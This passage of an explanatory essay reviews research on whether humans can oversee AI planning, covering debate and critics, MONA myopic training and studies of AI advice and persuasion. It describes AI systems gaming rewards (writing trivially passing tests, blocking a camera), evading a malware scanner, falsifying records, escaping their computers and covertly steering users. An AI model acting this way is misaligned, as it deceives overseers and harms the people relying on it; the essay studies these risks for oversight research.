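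Some of the fall in the AI's scores may be the disappointment that the formula predicts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI ideas in the first study were selected automatically from a large sample, while each person contributed only one idea. If the automatic selector shared the reviewers' tastes, it would have favoured ideas that looked better than they were. The paper also reports on a benchmark of seven research competitions in which ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with its performance. The novelty ratings may have been accurate, but choosing the most novel method would not have improved performance.

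Outside of research, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe three ways people misjudge new product ideas. They mistake fluent writing for merit, and AI writes fluently. They associate novelty with risk and impracticality, even when they say they want creative ideas. And they rely more on these shortcuts when they have a lot to read, which is more likely when AI produces so many ideas. In the formula, a longer list raises Eₙ but may lower r. A manager who reads 10 plans carefully, with r = 0.5, would gain 0.77s, slightly more than one who skims 100 with r = 0.3.

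A preference for fluent writing and a dislike of novelty can bias people's choices in opposite directions, and the strength of each bias depends on the setting. The researchers in the first study didn't mark the AI's ideas down for being novel, perhaps because their field rewards novelty. They rated versions rewritten in a uniform style, so fluent writing can't explain all of the AI's early lead. Youngblood and colleagues studied 130,882 chains of remixes on Artbreeder, a website where people remix one another's images. Users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, although the more novel ones led to more popular remixes.

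They also describe an experiment in which people and AI systems took turns developing code. Replacing the person who chose between versions with an AI did not worsen the results, as long as a person still wrote the instructions. This suggests that people sometimes contribute more by proposing than by choosing, and in those cases having them only choose would waste their stronger skill.

The shop can reduce some of these errors with little effort. De Freitas and colleagues suggest putting all proposals into the same format and hiding who or what wrote them. This would help most if the manager were comparing an AI's plans with the drivers' own suggestions, since a bias that favours all AI plans equally does no harm when every plan comes from an AI. They also suggest having an AI make the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it, to offset people's fear of novelty. Combining AI ratings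 with experts' past ratings could shorten the reading. A platform that ran 153 idea contests could have found every finalist this way while reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions, though most of that gain came from weighting the human ratings better.

### Can AI help people judge?

If a person can confirm a flaw more easily than find it, an AI that points out flaws should raise r. According to Leike, an AI critic in an early OpenAI experiment helped people find 50% more flaws in a piece of text than they found alone. In debate, another method, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. When a manager is choosing among plans, the critic only has to help them see which plan has the least serious flaws, not show that a plan has none.

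*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple kinds of help. In the first experiment, 192 people answered hard questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. They guessed first, then talked to an AI that they knew was usually right, and answered again. Half of them also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation. On average, people were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards. The AI alone was right 75% of the time.

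If each question were a choice between two plans, these figures would correspond to an r of about 0.16 before the conversation, 0.61 after it, and 0.71 for someone who always took the AI's answer. Talking to the AI greatly improved people's judgment, and they would have done better still by adopting all of its answers. But most of the gain came from adopting its answers, so that gain would disappear if the AI were trying to mislead them.

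Reading arguments for both sides didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. But it made people less ready to adopt the AI's answer, and they were right more often when the AI was wrong. This is encouraging, since that is when a human judge is most needed, though the researchers found this in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions. They saw an AI's answer with its reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, probably because they found support for some of its claims and took that as support for its conclusion. Experts thought only about 40% of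 the AI's suggested questions would have helped a layperson, so better suggestions might have worked. Ten other people who did the research without AI were right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

Earlier studies were more favourable to debate, but they compared it with an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who trusts such an adviser does no better than chance, so it is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of this kind had helped human judges more than hearing a modern AI argue for its own answer. Their own experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, and better critics may help more. But a better AI is also right more often, which gives people more reason to trust it and less practice at catching its mistakes.

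Explanations can even make an AI's recommendations less useful. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people screening ideas made better decisions when an AI recommended, without giving reasons, which ones to pass or reject. When it added written reasons, people followed its advice more often but decided no better than people working without it. They looked less closely at the ideas, especially the borderline ones, where their own judgment was most useful.

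### Trying plans instead of reading them

The manager could also have workers try several plans on a small scale and compare the results. Suppose judging a plan by reading it gives r = 0.3, and judging it by a month's trial at one branch gives r = 0.8. According to the table, choosing the best of 10 random plans by trial prevents 65 late deliveries a week, while choosing the best of 100 by reading prevents 55. Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of experts' time to try 43 ideas, but as AI workers get cheaper and more reliable, planners will be able to try many more plans.

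A trial only improves judgment about effects that show up while it runs. A month-long trial at one branch would favour the routes that cut the drivers' lunch breaks, because the drivers don't quit until spring. Some plans, such as moving the warehouse, can't be tried on a small scale, and others are too dangerous to try at all. Leike's example is code that an AI may have written to break out of the computer it runs on. Nobody can safely run the code, so someone has to judge it by reading it. Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

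## Can people who approve each step get results beyond their own ability?

A manager can approve or reject a worker's plan one step at a time instead of judging it all at once. Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes a version of this with an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur can therefore act on more careful judgments than Hugh has time to make. But Christiano grants that Arthur won't always act as well as possible, because some actions have good consequences that Hugh can't anticipate. For example, Hugh might not give the best move in a chess game the highest rating.

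MONA, a training method in which an overseer's approval replaces the worker's own foresight, formalizes the idea. Two theorems about it partly answer the question of how much better Arthur can do than Hugh.

### Where the foresight comes from

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in situation s learns to pick the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and v(s′) is the total reward the system can expect from then on. E is an average over possible outcomes. The system learns v from experience, so a reward at the end of a task strengthens the early steps that led to it. A system can discover long plans this way that no one taught it, and a route worker could learn to corrupt the delivery records on Monday because this raises its score on Friday.

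MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the part about the future. The worker learns to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards never change the score of an earlier step.

*MONA* includes a proof that its worker gains only from influencing the current situation, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary system gains from influencing every later situation and reward in the task. So the worker has no incentive to set up a trick that brings a reward three steps later. It still has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer, and MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit inside one step. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge, which may mean very small steps for a very capable system.

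### Two theorems and a day's deliveries

According to one of the theorems, a MONA worker behaves optimally if the overseer has perfect foresight. If A(s, a) equals the reward that would follow from continuing optimally, the two formulas above have the same solution. So short-sighted training doesn't limit the result by itself, but an overseer with perfect foresight wouldn't need much help with planning.

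The other theorem is closer to real life. Suppose the overseer is an expert whose way of doing the job may not be the best, and A(s, a) is the reward that would follow if the expert took over after this step and carried on as usual. Then the worker does at least as well as the expert in every situation.

Suppose the shop's dispatcher decides each day when to load the vans and when to send them out. The dispatcher habitually loads them in the morning and sends them out at eight.

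| Loading | Departure | Deliveries on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the morning | Eight | 20 |
| In the morning | Nine, after the school traffic | 24 |
| The night before | Eight | 18 |
| The night before | Six, before any traffic | 35 |

Loading the vans the night before is slightly worse if they still leave at eight, because some customers cancel overnight and the crews have to unpack. Vans loaded in the morning can't leave at six.

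The worker first proposes loading times. The dispatcher assumes the vans will leave at eight as usual, and so expects 20 on-time deliveries from morning loading and 18 from night loading. The worker loads in the morning, then proposes departure times. The dispatcher had never thought of waiting until nine, but can see that it would allow 24 on-time deliveries. The worker makes all 24 on time, four more than the dispatcher would have managed.

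The guarantee follows from the policy-improvement theorem. If the worker replaces one of the expert's steps with a step that scores at least as high, and the expert does the rest, the total can't fall. The same argument applies to each later step until the worker has made every choice.

However, the worker never reaches 35. Loading at night helps only if the vans leave at six, and the dispatcher scores it assuming they won't. *MONA* calls this a one-step improvement on the expert, where perfect imitation would be a zero-step improvement. The worker can improve any single step, but it misses improvements that need two unusual steps in a row if the first looks bad without the second. With perfect foresight, the dispatcher would have scored night loading at 35.

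The dispatcher could base a second round of approvals on the worker's habits. The worker would choose to leave at six if the vans were already loaded, so the dispatcher would now score night loading at 35. Repeating this process eventually reaches the best policy in small, well-defined problems. But the dispatcher has to know what the worker would do in a situation that has never come up, and how it would turn out.

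The theorem also assumes that the dispatcher's estimates are exact. Suppose the dispatcher believes that leaving at ten would result in 30 on-time deliveries, when the true figure is 15. The worker will leave at ten and make fewer on-time deliveries than under the dispatcher's old habit. A worker that looks for the highest approval is quite likely to find the options the overseer overrates, just as the highest-scoring plan on a list is usually worse than its score suggests.

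### What the experiments found

In one of the paper's experiments, an AI model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model was then rewarded for the share of tests its program passed. One problem was to determine whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. The model could exploit the scoring by first writing ten correct tests for which the answer is yes, and then writing a program that always answers yes, which would pass them all.

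The researchers trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same feedback. The only difference was that in ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced how the model had written the tests. Models of both kinds tried writing correct but overly simple tests during training, but only the ordinary ones learned to do it. Those models scored highly on their own tests and badly on better tests that they never saw. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests and higher on the hidden ones.

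To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the models to act as bad programmers, which is not how anyone trains a real system. The models could also still cheat within a single step by writing a program that lists the expected answer to each test. A small penalty for long programs discouraged this.

Another of the paper's experiments used a grid of sixteen squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system earned one point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost a hundredth of a point for each move. The task ended when the camera saw a box go in. The researchers wanted the system to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera's view with one of the boxes and then pushing both into the hole.

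To set the approval, the researchers calculated how good each position was for a system that already did the job as intended. With this approval, the MONA system pushed in one box. The researchers also let the system look ahead by more moves, up to the 50 that the task allowed, which gradually turns MONA into ordinary training. As the system looked further ahead, it blocked the camera more often.

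They then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the system that looked only one move ahead did the job less consistently. Looking a few moves further ahead helped, and even with large errors there was a setting at which it did well without blocking the camera. But very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval, though without approval a system had to look further ahead to do the job at all.

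The system could safely look further ahead when cheating was harder. When the researchers changed the boxes so that it took two or three to block the camera, the safe number of steps grew. At the shop, nobody would know how many steps the cleverest trick takes, so the manager would have to guess cautiously.

These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step tricks, but not that people can use it to get results beyond their own ability, because the approval on the grid came from a system that already did the job perfectly. Errors in human approval are also unlikely to be random, since a dispatcher who never thinks of leaving at six makes the same mistake every day.

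Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried a less perfect overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). Heath first checked the published training results for the grid. The ordinary system cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA system never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the calculated approval with one learned from examples. One simple model predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended result, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two.

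The best of these systems never cheated either, but it did the job only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about learned approval in general, because Heath trained the systems for at most about 3,000 steps, where the original researchers used about a million, and mostly ran each setting only once. A system that fails at almost everything also has few chances to cheat. Longer training might have produced a useful system, or brought the cheating back.

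### How to arrive at an approval

The theorems leave open how the overseer should form the estimate. *MONA* lists six ways, roughly from the safest to the least safe. At the shop, they would look like this:

| How the dispatcher scores a step | What the worker can learn | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts how the day would go if the dispatcher finished the job | Steps the dispatcher could build on | The worker never learns good steps that only it could follow up |
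| Forecasts how the day would go if the worker carried on | Steps whose point the dispatcher can see | The dispatcher misjudges a step |
| Asks a better forecaster | Steps the forecaster understands | The forecaster correctly predicts a high score that comes from a trick |
| Finishes the job, in a simulation or for real, and scores the result | Steps that work in the dispatcher's hands, even if nobody knows why | The dispatcher completes a trick without noticing |
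| Lets the worker finish in a simulation and scores the result | Anything that works in the simulation | Tricks that the simulation allows |
| Lets the worker finish for real and scores the result | Anything ordinary training would teach | All the tricks ordinary training would teach |

The more approval depends on outcomes, the more freedom the worker has to discover things, and the more easily it can learn a trick. The method at the bottom of the table no longer has MONA's defining features.

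The researchers think the overseer should often forecast how useful a step will be if the worker carries on, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one and carrying it out. In the van example, a dispatcher who imagines finishing the job personally scores night loading at 18, while one who realises that the worker would next send the vans out at six scores it at 35.

Before the dispatcher decides, the worker could also explain why a step is a good idea. This is probably the most promising way past the limit of one-step improvement, because the worker can mention the early departure when it proposes night loading. But it also gives the worker more room to talk the dispatcher into a bad step. The overseer can also spend far more effort on an approval than anyone could afford during the work itself. During training, a team could take a week to score a step that the worker will later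 take in a second. (A company could hand the scoring to a prediction market or a research team, but then it has to trust them to want what it wants.)

### The price of understanding every step

However overseers decide what to approve, they lose plans they can't understand, whether good or bad. The researchers accept that MONA would be unlikely to produce anything like move 37, because that move's value surprised even expert players. Christiano made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, with the example of an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and gives an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

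The researchers' defence is that people can't tell whether a strange plan is a discovery or exploits a flaw in the score used to judge it. In Go, the rules determine exactly who has won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But if a score only roughly reflects what people want, a strange plan with a high score could be either. How much it's worth giving up to avoid plans that exploit flaws depends on how much damage they could do.

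For this reason they don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think current systems can do only limited damage, and they advise developers to watch for cheating and fix it when they find it. They expect this to stop working as systems become more capable. Suppose a company trains an AI to make money, and the AI finds that it can send out ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A basic scanner would catch the code. But if the company uses the scanner's results in ordinary training, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to a weak antibiotic, which kills most of the bacteria but leaves the resistant ones behind. Under MONA the AI has no reason to compress the code, because doing so wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

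They also say that MONA offers no guarantee. Each step in a series could look good to the overseer while the series as a whole adds up to a trick, though they think a worker is much less likely to find such a series by chance than by searching for it. Some training may also leave an AI with aims of its own, which it may pursue whatever the overseer rewards.

### Is it worth the handicap?

In 2020, before MONA existed, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised short-horizon training, partly because it makes the overseer's job far harder. To train AlphaGo on outcomes, its developers only needed a rule for who had won. To train it on approval, they would have had to know how good each move was, which Ngo thinks would have set the program back by years or decades. Similarly, the shop can easily count how many sofas arrived on time, but the dispatcher may not know at nine in the evening whether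 a loading plan will help.

Ngo also argued that a short horizon in training makes no inherent difference to how an AI thinks. A worker seeking approval for its departure times still has to predict the traffic, and one seeking approval for a ten-year plan may have to think ten years ahead. Anyone can also turn approvals into rewards that lead an ordinary long-horizon system to make the same choices, by setting the reward for each step to its approval minus the highest approval available at the next step.

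In the van example, the reward for morning loading is 20 − 24 = −4, and for night loading it is 18 − 35 = −17. No step follows departure, so nothing is subtracted from its reward, which is 24 for leaving at nine and 35 for leaving at six. The total is −4 + 24 = 20 for loading in the morning and leaving at nine, and −17 + 35 = 18 for loading at night and leaving at six. A system that maximizes its total reward therefore loads in the morning, like the MONA worker, even though it looks ahead.

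This objection is correct but weaker than it seems. Nobody would write down a penalty of 17 for night loading unless they already had the dispatcher's approvals, and then they might as well use those directly. The calculation does show that the protection comes from the dispatcher's forecasts, which limit a system trained on those rewards however far ahead it looks. Ngo accepts that the equivalence fails if the AI can tamper with its own training, but he thinks an AI is unlikely to learn to do that by accident.

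Ngo's objection about manipulation is more serious. He imagines an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, it may sway the overseer into giving a higher score. Ngo doubts that a less detailed prediction would be enough to train a very capable AI. For example, an overseer who wants a rocket would have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need.

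Ngo may be asking too much of the overseer. The shop's manager can see that a month of driving times would be useful without predicting any of them, and an engineer can approve an order for standard bolts without picturing the finished rocket. The noisy approvals on the grid slightly support the idea that rough forecasts are enough. But some plans depend on details from the start, and for those Ngo is probably right.

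Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, replied to Ngo that a small mistake in a reward for outcomes can give an AI a reason to do something catastrophic, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. A small mistake in approval is much less likely to do this, because the overseer would have to approve the steps towards power. Shah agreed that approval is a significant handicap if people can specify the right reward for outcomes, and the disagreement is partly about how often people can do that.

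Christiano also worries about this handicap. He points out that running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to judge it, and becomes more important as engineers improve and their managers become less able to judge their decisions. So a company that uses only approval is likely to fall behind a rival that also uses outcomes, and he fears that developers will often feel pressure to use outcomes.

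That choice may not keep the worker's horizon short for long. Suppose the shop scores its workers on each day's recorded deliveries, and a worker learns to falsify the records. A month later, the shop finds out from angry customers and trains the worker not to do it again. The worker may learn to be honest, or it may learn to falsify records in ways that customers' complaints won't expose. In the second case, the shop has unintentionally taught it to care about what happens a month later. If the shop keeps correcting the tricks it finds, it may end up with a worker whose tricks it can't find. Christiano made what he called a wild guess of a 40% chance that this general kind of tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques. Companies do have reasons to resist it, since a worker that falsifies records cheats its own employer first.

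The pressure to base an AI's feedback on outcomes is strongest where results come quickly, as with code or a day's deliveries. It is weaker for the choices that the division of labour was meant to leave to people. As Ngo acknowledges, nobody can wait decades to see whether a plan worked before giving an AI feedback, so every company has to rely partly on forecasts for plans that long.

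## Does AI advice remove the limit or hide it?

A planner can also consult an AI before choosing any subgoal. The shop's manager might describe the late deliveries and ask what to do about them. According to one argument, such advice can't help the shop unless the AI takes over the planning.

The argument's premise is that the manager either accepts only advice that passes their own judgment or sometimes accepts advice they can't assess. In the first case, the manager will reject every good plan they mistake for a bad one, so their judgment still limits the result. In the second, the manager escapes that limit, but the AI has chosen the subgoal and the manager only passes on the order, so the shop has given up human planning.

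Deference means adopting an adviser's recommendation without being able to check the reasons for it. Suppose the AI recommends the scheme that would prevent 110 late deliveries a week, but nobody at the shop can understand it. A manager who refuses it can prevent at most 90, by correcting the promised dates. A manager who defers prevents 110 if the AI is right and honest, but can't tell beforehand whether it is.

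The argument is weak because it treats the manager's judgment as fixed. Suppose the AI instead points out that half of last month's late sofas reached the warehouse after the date the shop had promised. The manager can check this against twenty order forms, then decide to correct the dates for a reason they understand. The advice still has to pass the manager's judgment, but it improves that judgment first, so the planning ceiling rises from 60 to 90.

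AI advice can raise the ceiling without the planner having to defer to the AI, when it offers facts or reasons that the planner can check with reasonable effort. But the planner may not notice facts that the AI left out. When two projects are both sensible, there are usually true points in favor of each, so an adviser can settle the choice by selecting which points to mention, without saying anything false.

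People also sensibly defer to advisers such as doctors, because they can judge an adviser's record even when they can't judge the advice. If the AI has suggested thirty small changes and twenty-six of them worked, accepting the next one is reasonable. But the shop chooses one large project a year, so a record on such choices would take decades to build. A record on small choices is weak evidence about large ones, because an AI with aims of its own would have good reason to behave well until a large choice came along.

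A planner can also defer to AI only on questions they can't answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either did alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and taken the model's answer to the rest. This can improve a team's answers without anyone assessing the model's advice, but the gain shrinks as models become able to answer the questions people already can.

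### Choosing which advice to follow

The best evidence from real businesses comes from a twelve-week experiment in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave half of 640 entrepreneurs an AI business assistant built on GPT-4 and the other half standard business guides. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, the entrepreneurs consulted the assistant over WhatsApp, and it answered each question with three to five numbered recommendations.

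On average, the researchers detected no effect on revenues or profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the researchers traced the difference to which advice people acted on. The weaker group was more likely to take generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, while the stronger group more often adapted the advice to their businesses. One entrepreneur used it to plan backup power for blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafe.

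The owners who cut their prices understood the advice and judged it sound, but it left them worse off than the owners with the guides. A lower price obviously brings in customers, but it is easier to miss that the profit on each sale may disappear. The average entrepreneur received nearly two dozen suggestions, so using the advice was much like picking from a long list of plans, where the gain depends on how well the person picks.

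The results for the two groups come from splitting the sample, and the gain for the stronger businesses is uncertain. A model newer than GPT-4 would presumably make fewer harmful suggestions, which might help the weaker owners most, but that improvement would come from the AI's judgment rather than theirs.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a similar trade-off among 20 professional data scientists with varying expertise, who used the same AI agent on the same hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often split up the task and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test.

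Advice can also change what people do without improving their judgment. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. The AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of the economics did not change much. Some of them may still have understood why they should cut their own budget, so the study is only modest evidence that people deferred to the AI.

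### What the final say costs

If people keep the final say, the result may be worse than the AI's own choice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

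The sign of the result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from the same experiment, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
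| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, people were 14 percentage points more accurate with AI advice than without it, but 4 points less accurate than the AI deciding alone. A shop might accept that loss for safety, but the loss would probably grow if the AI improved and the people didn't.

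In over 95% of these human-AI systems, people made the final decision after hearing from the AI, as the shop's manager would. But most of the tasks had a fixed set of answers, and choosing a subgoal is more open-ended. In tasks where people had to create something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiments ended in 2023, but newer ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the idea of dividing planning from execution, but the studies differ in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

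*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. An AI model recommended investments, and bankers could change its recommendations. Their changes significantly altered the type of advice but not its average quality.

The researchers then gave customers either the AI's advice or the bankers' version of it. Customers followed the bankers' version more closely, especially on riskier loans, and ended up better off. They followed it just as closely when the researchers presented it as the work of a banker alone. In a further experiment, people seemed to respond to the banker's involvement because it felt reassuring, and the researchers found no sign that they expected better advice.

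This is an advantage, since a plan often needs other people to go along with it. The shop's drivers may accept new routes more readily from the manager than from an AI. But they would be just as trusting if the advice were bad, or if the manager signed whatever the AI recommended.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can make a decision worse even when the adviser is honest and well informed. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that traffic is the main cause of late deliveries. The drivers then complain about traffic, which they are three times as likely to do if it is the main cause. The odds are now 3 to 1, or 75%. The manager asks an AI, which also estimates 75% based on the same complaints. If the manager treats this as fresh evidence, they multiply the odds by three again and get 9 to 1, or 90%. The AI's answer added no new evidence, but a manager who would have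 checked the order forms at 75% may not bother at 90%.

This mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model its effect on people who take AI advice. They write H for what the person knows and A for the AI's recommendation, and v for how much a piece of information would reduce the expected loss if someone used it perfectly. The most that the advice can add is then

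v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The most a person can gain from advice is the value of the advice and their existing knowledge together, minus the value of that knowledge alone. Their actual gain is this amount minus a penalty for using the advice badly, so advice does harm whenever the penalty is larger. In the example, the advice adds nothing and the penalty comes from skipping the check.

In the model, the result depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If there is little overlap, the advice helps even someone who counts shared evidence twice. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. With a large overlap, the person does best deciding without advice until the AI is good enough to decide alone. If AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, letting the AI decide eventually gives the best results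 in every case. The model treats the AI purely as a source of information, so it leaves out the safety reasons for keeping people in charge.

A study of hundreds of radiologists gives some evidence of this mistake. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes the study, which was by the economist Alex Moehring and others. An AI that outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists didn't improve their average performance. They gave its predictions too little weight and ignored that it often used the same information they did. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI might help people more if it were trained on information they don't see. At the shop, this would mean giving the adviser the warehouse records instead of the drivers' complaints.

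Another remedy is the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. Using existing data on over 41,000 human decisions, from medical diagnosis to spotting false headlines, the researchers calculated how often the method would have been right. It was right more often than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

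The improvement came from cases where the AI was right and the person disagreed. People who saw the AI's advice adopted it in only 34% of these cases, while the second person sided with the AI in 71%. The method did worse when the AI was wrong. People who had already formed a view rejected 80% of bad advice, but the second person rejected only 47%, because people and AI tend to make the same mistakes. So the method stops the manager from counting the drivers' complaints twice, but if the manager and the AI both blame traffic because of those complaints, the shop will treat the question as settled.

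The method also keeps a human limit. If the judgments are independent, people are right with probability p and the AI with probability q, the method is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are right, where the two people are right and the AI is wrong, and where the AI and the second person are right. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.77, the AI's average accuracy in the datasets, the method is right 81% of the time, more often than a person or the AI alone. But an AI that is right more than about 84% of the time would do better alone. Even a perfect AI would raise the method's accuracy to only 91%, because two people can be wrong together and outvote it. The scheme that prevents 110 late deliveries would probably fail at the shop for this reason.

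### Steering by the adviser

An AI adviser may also steer the planner toward a particular view. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Advice can improve a planner's judgment only by giving reasons the planner can inspect. Two recent experiments on political opinions seem to support different conclusions about how worried planners should be.

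In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' minds in written conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching.

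The number of claims a partner made predicted the change in people's opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell when a partner was making things up, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought it had lied. This weakens the idea that planners can safely take advice they can check. The manager could check any one of 37 claims, but not all of them in fifteen minutes.

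In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied hidden persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. Some of their 3,160 participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to have such a conversation.

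These findings are compatible. AI persuades very well when people give it their attention, but in daily life they seldom give it much attention on politics. Managers give an AI that attention whenever they ask it what to do about late deliveries, which is also the subject on which its advice could mislead them. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. This would reassure a voter more than a manager, who may act on the advice before its effect fades, for example by signing a year's contract the next morning.

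An AI can secretly steer people who ask it for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated options such as weight-loss drugs before and after talking to an AI. When the AI had secret instructions to promote a worse option, the share of people who preferred a worse option rose by up to 38 percentage points on the financial questions. More than three quarters of the people it steered still called it helpful.

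The closest test of expert planning is Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial from Anthropic. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used an AI agent to analyse an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Their decisions included whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar spent and, at the end, whether to recommend keeping the programme. Without the specialists' knowledge, the researchers flipped a coin for each decision to choose which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

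Participants in one study followed the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

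The agent also greatly improved the specialists' execution. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. But a coin flip decided most of the specialists' judgment calls. Both options were defensible, so they may have seen little reason to resist. A real adviser's leanings aren't random, though, and if a thousand shops ask the same AI, they may all make the same questionable choice and take their agreement as confirmation.

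### How to tell whether people still plan

Formal authority is poor evidence that people are planning. *rTaste* (2026) reports that METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. That is reassuring about who signs off, but the specialists in the trial also signed off on everything. Their sense of ownership and fluent explanations would also have misled anyone who took them as evidence of planning.

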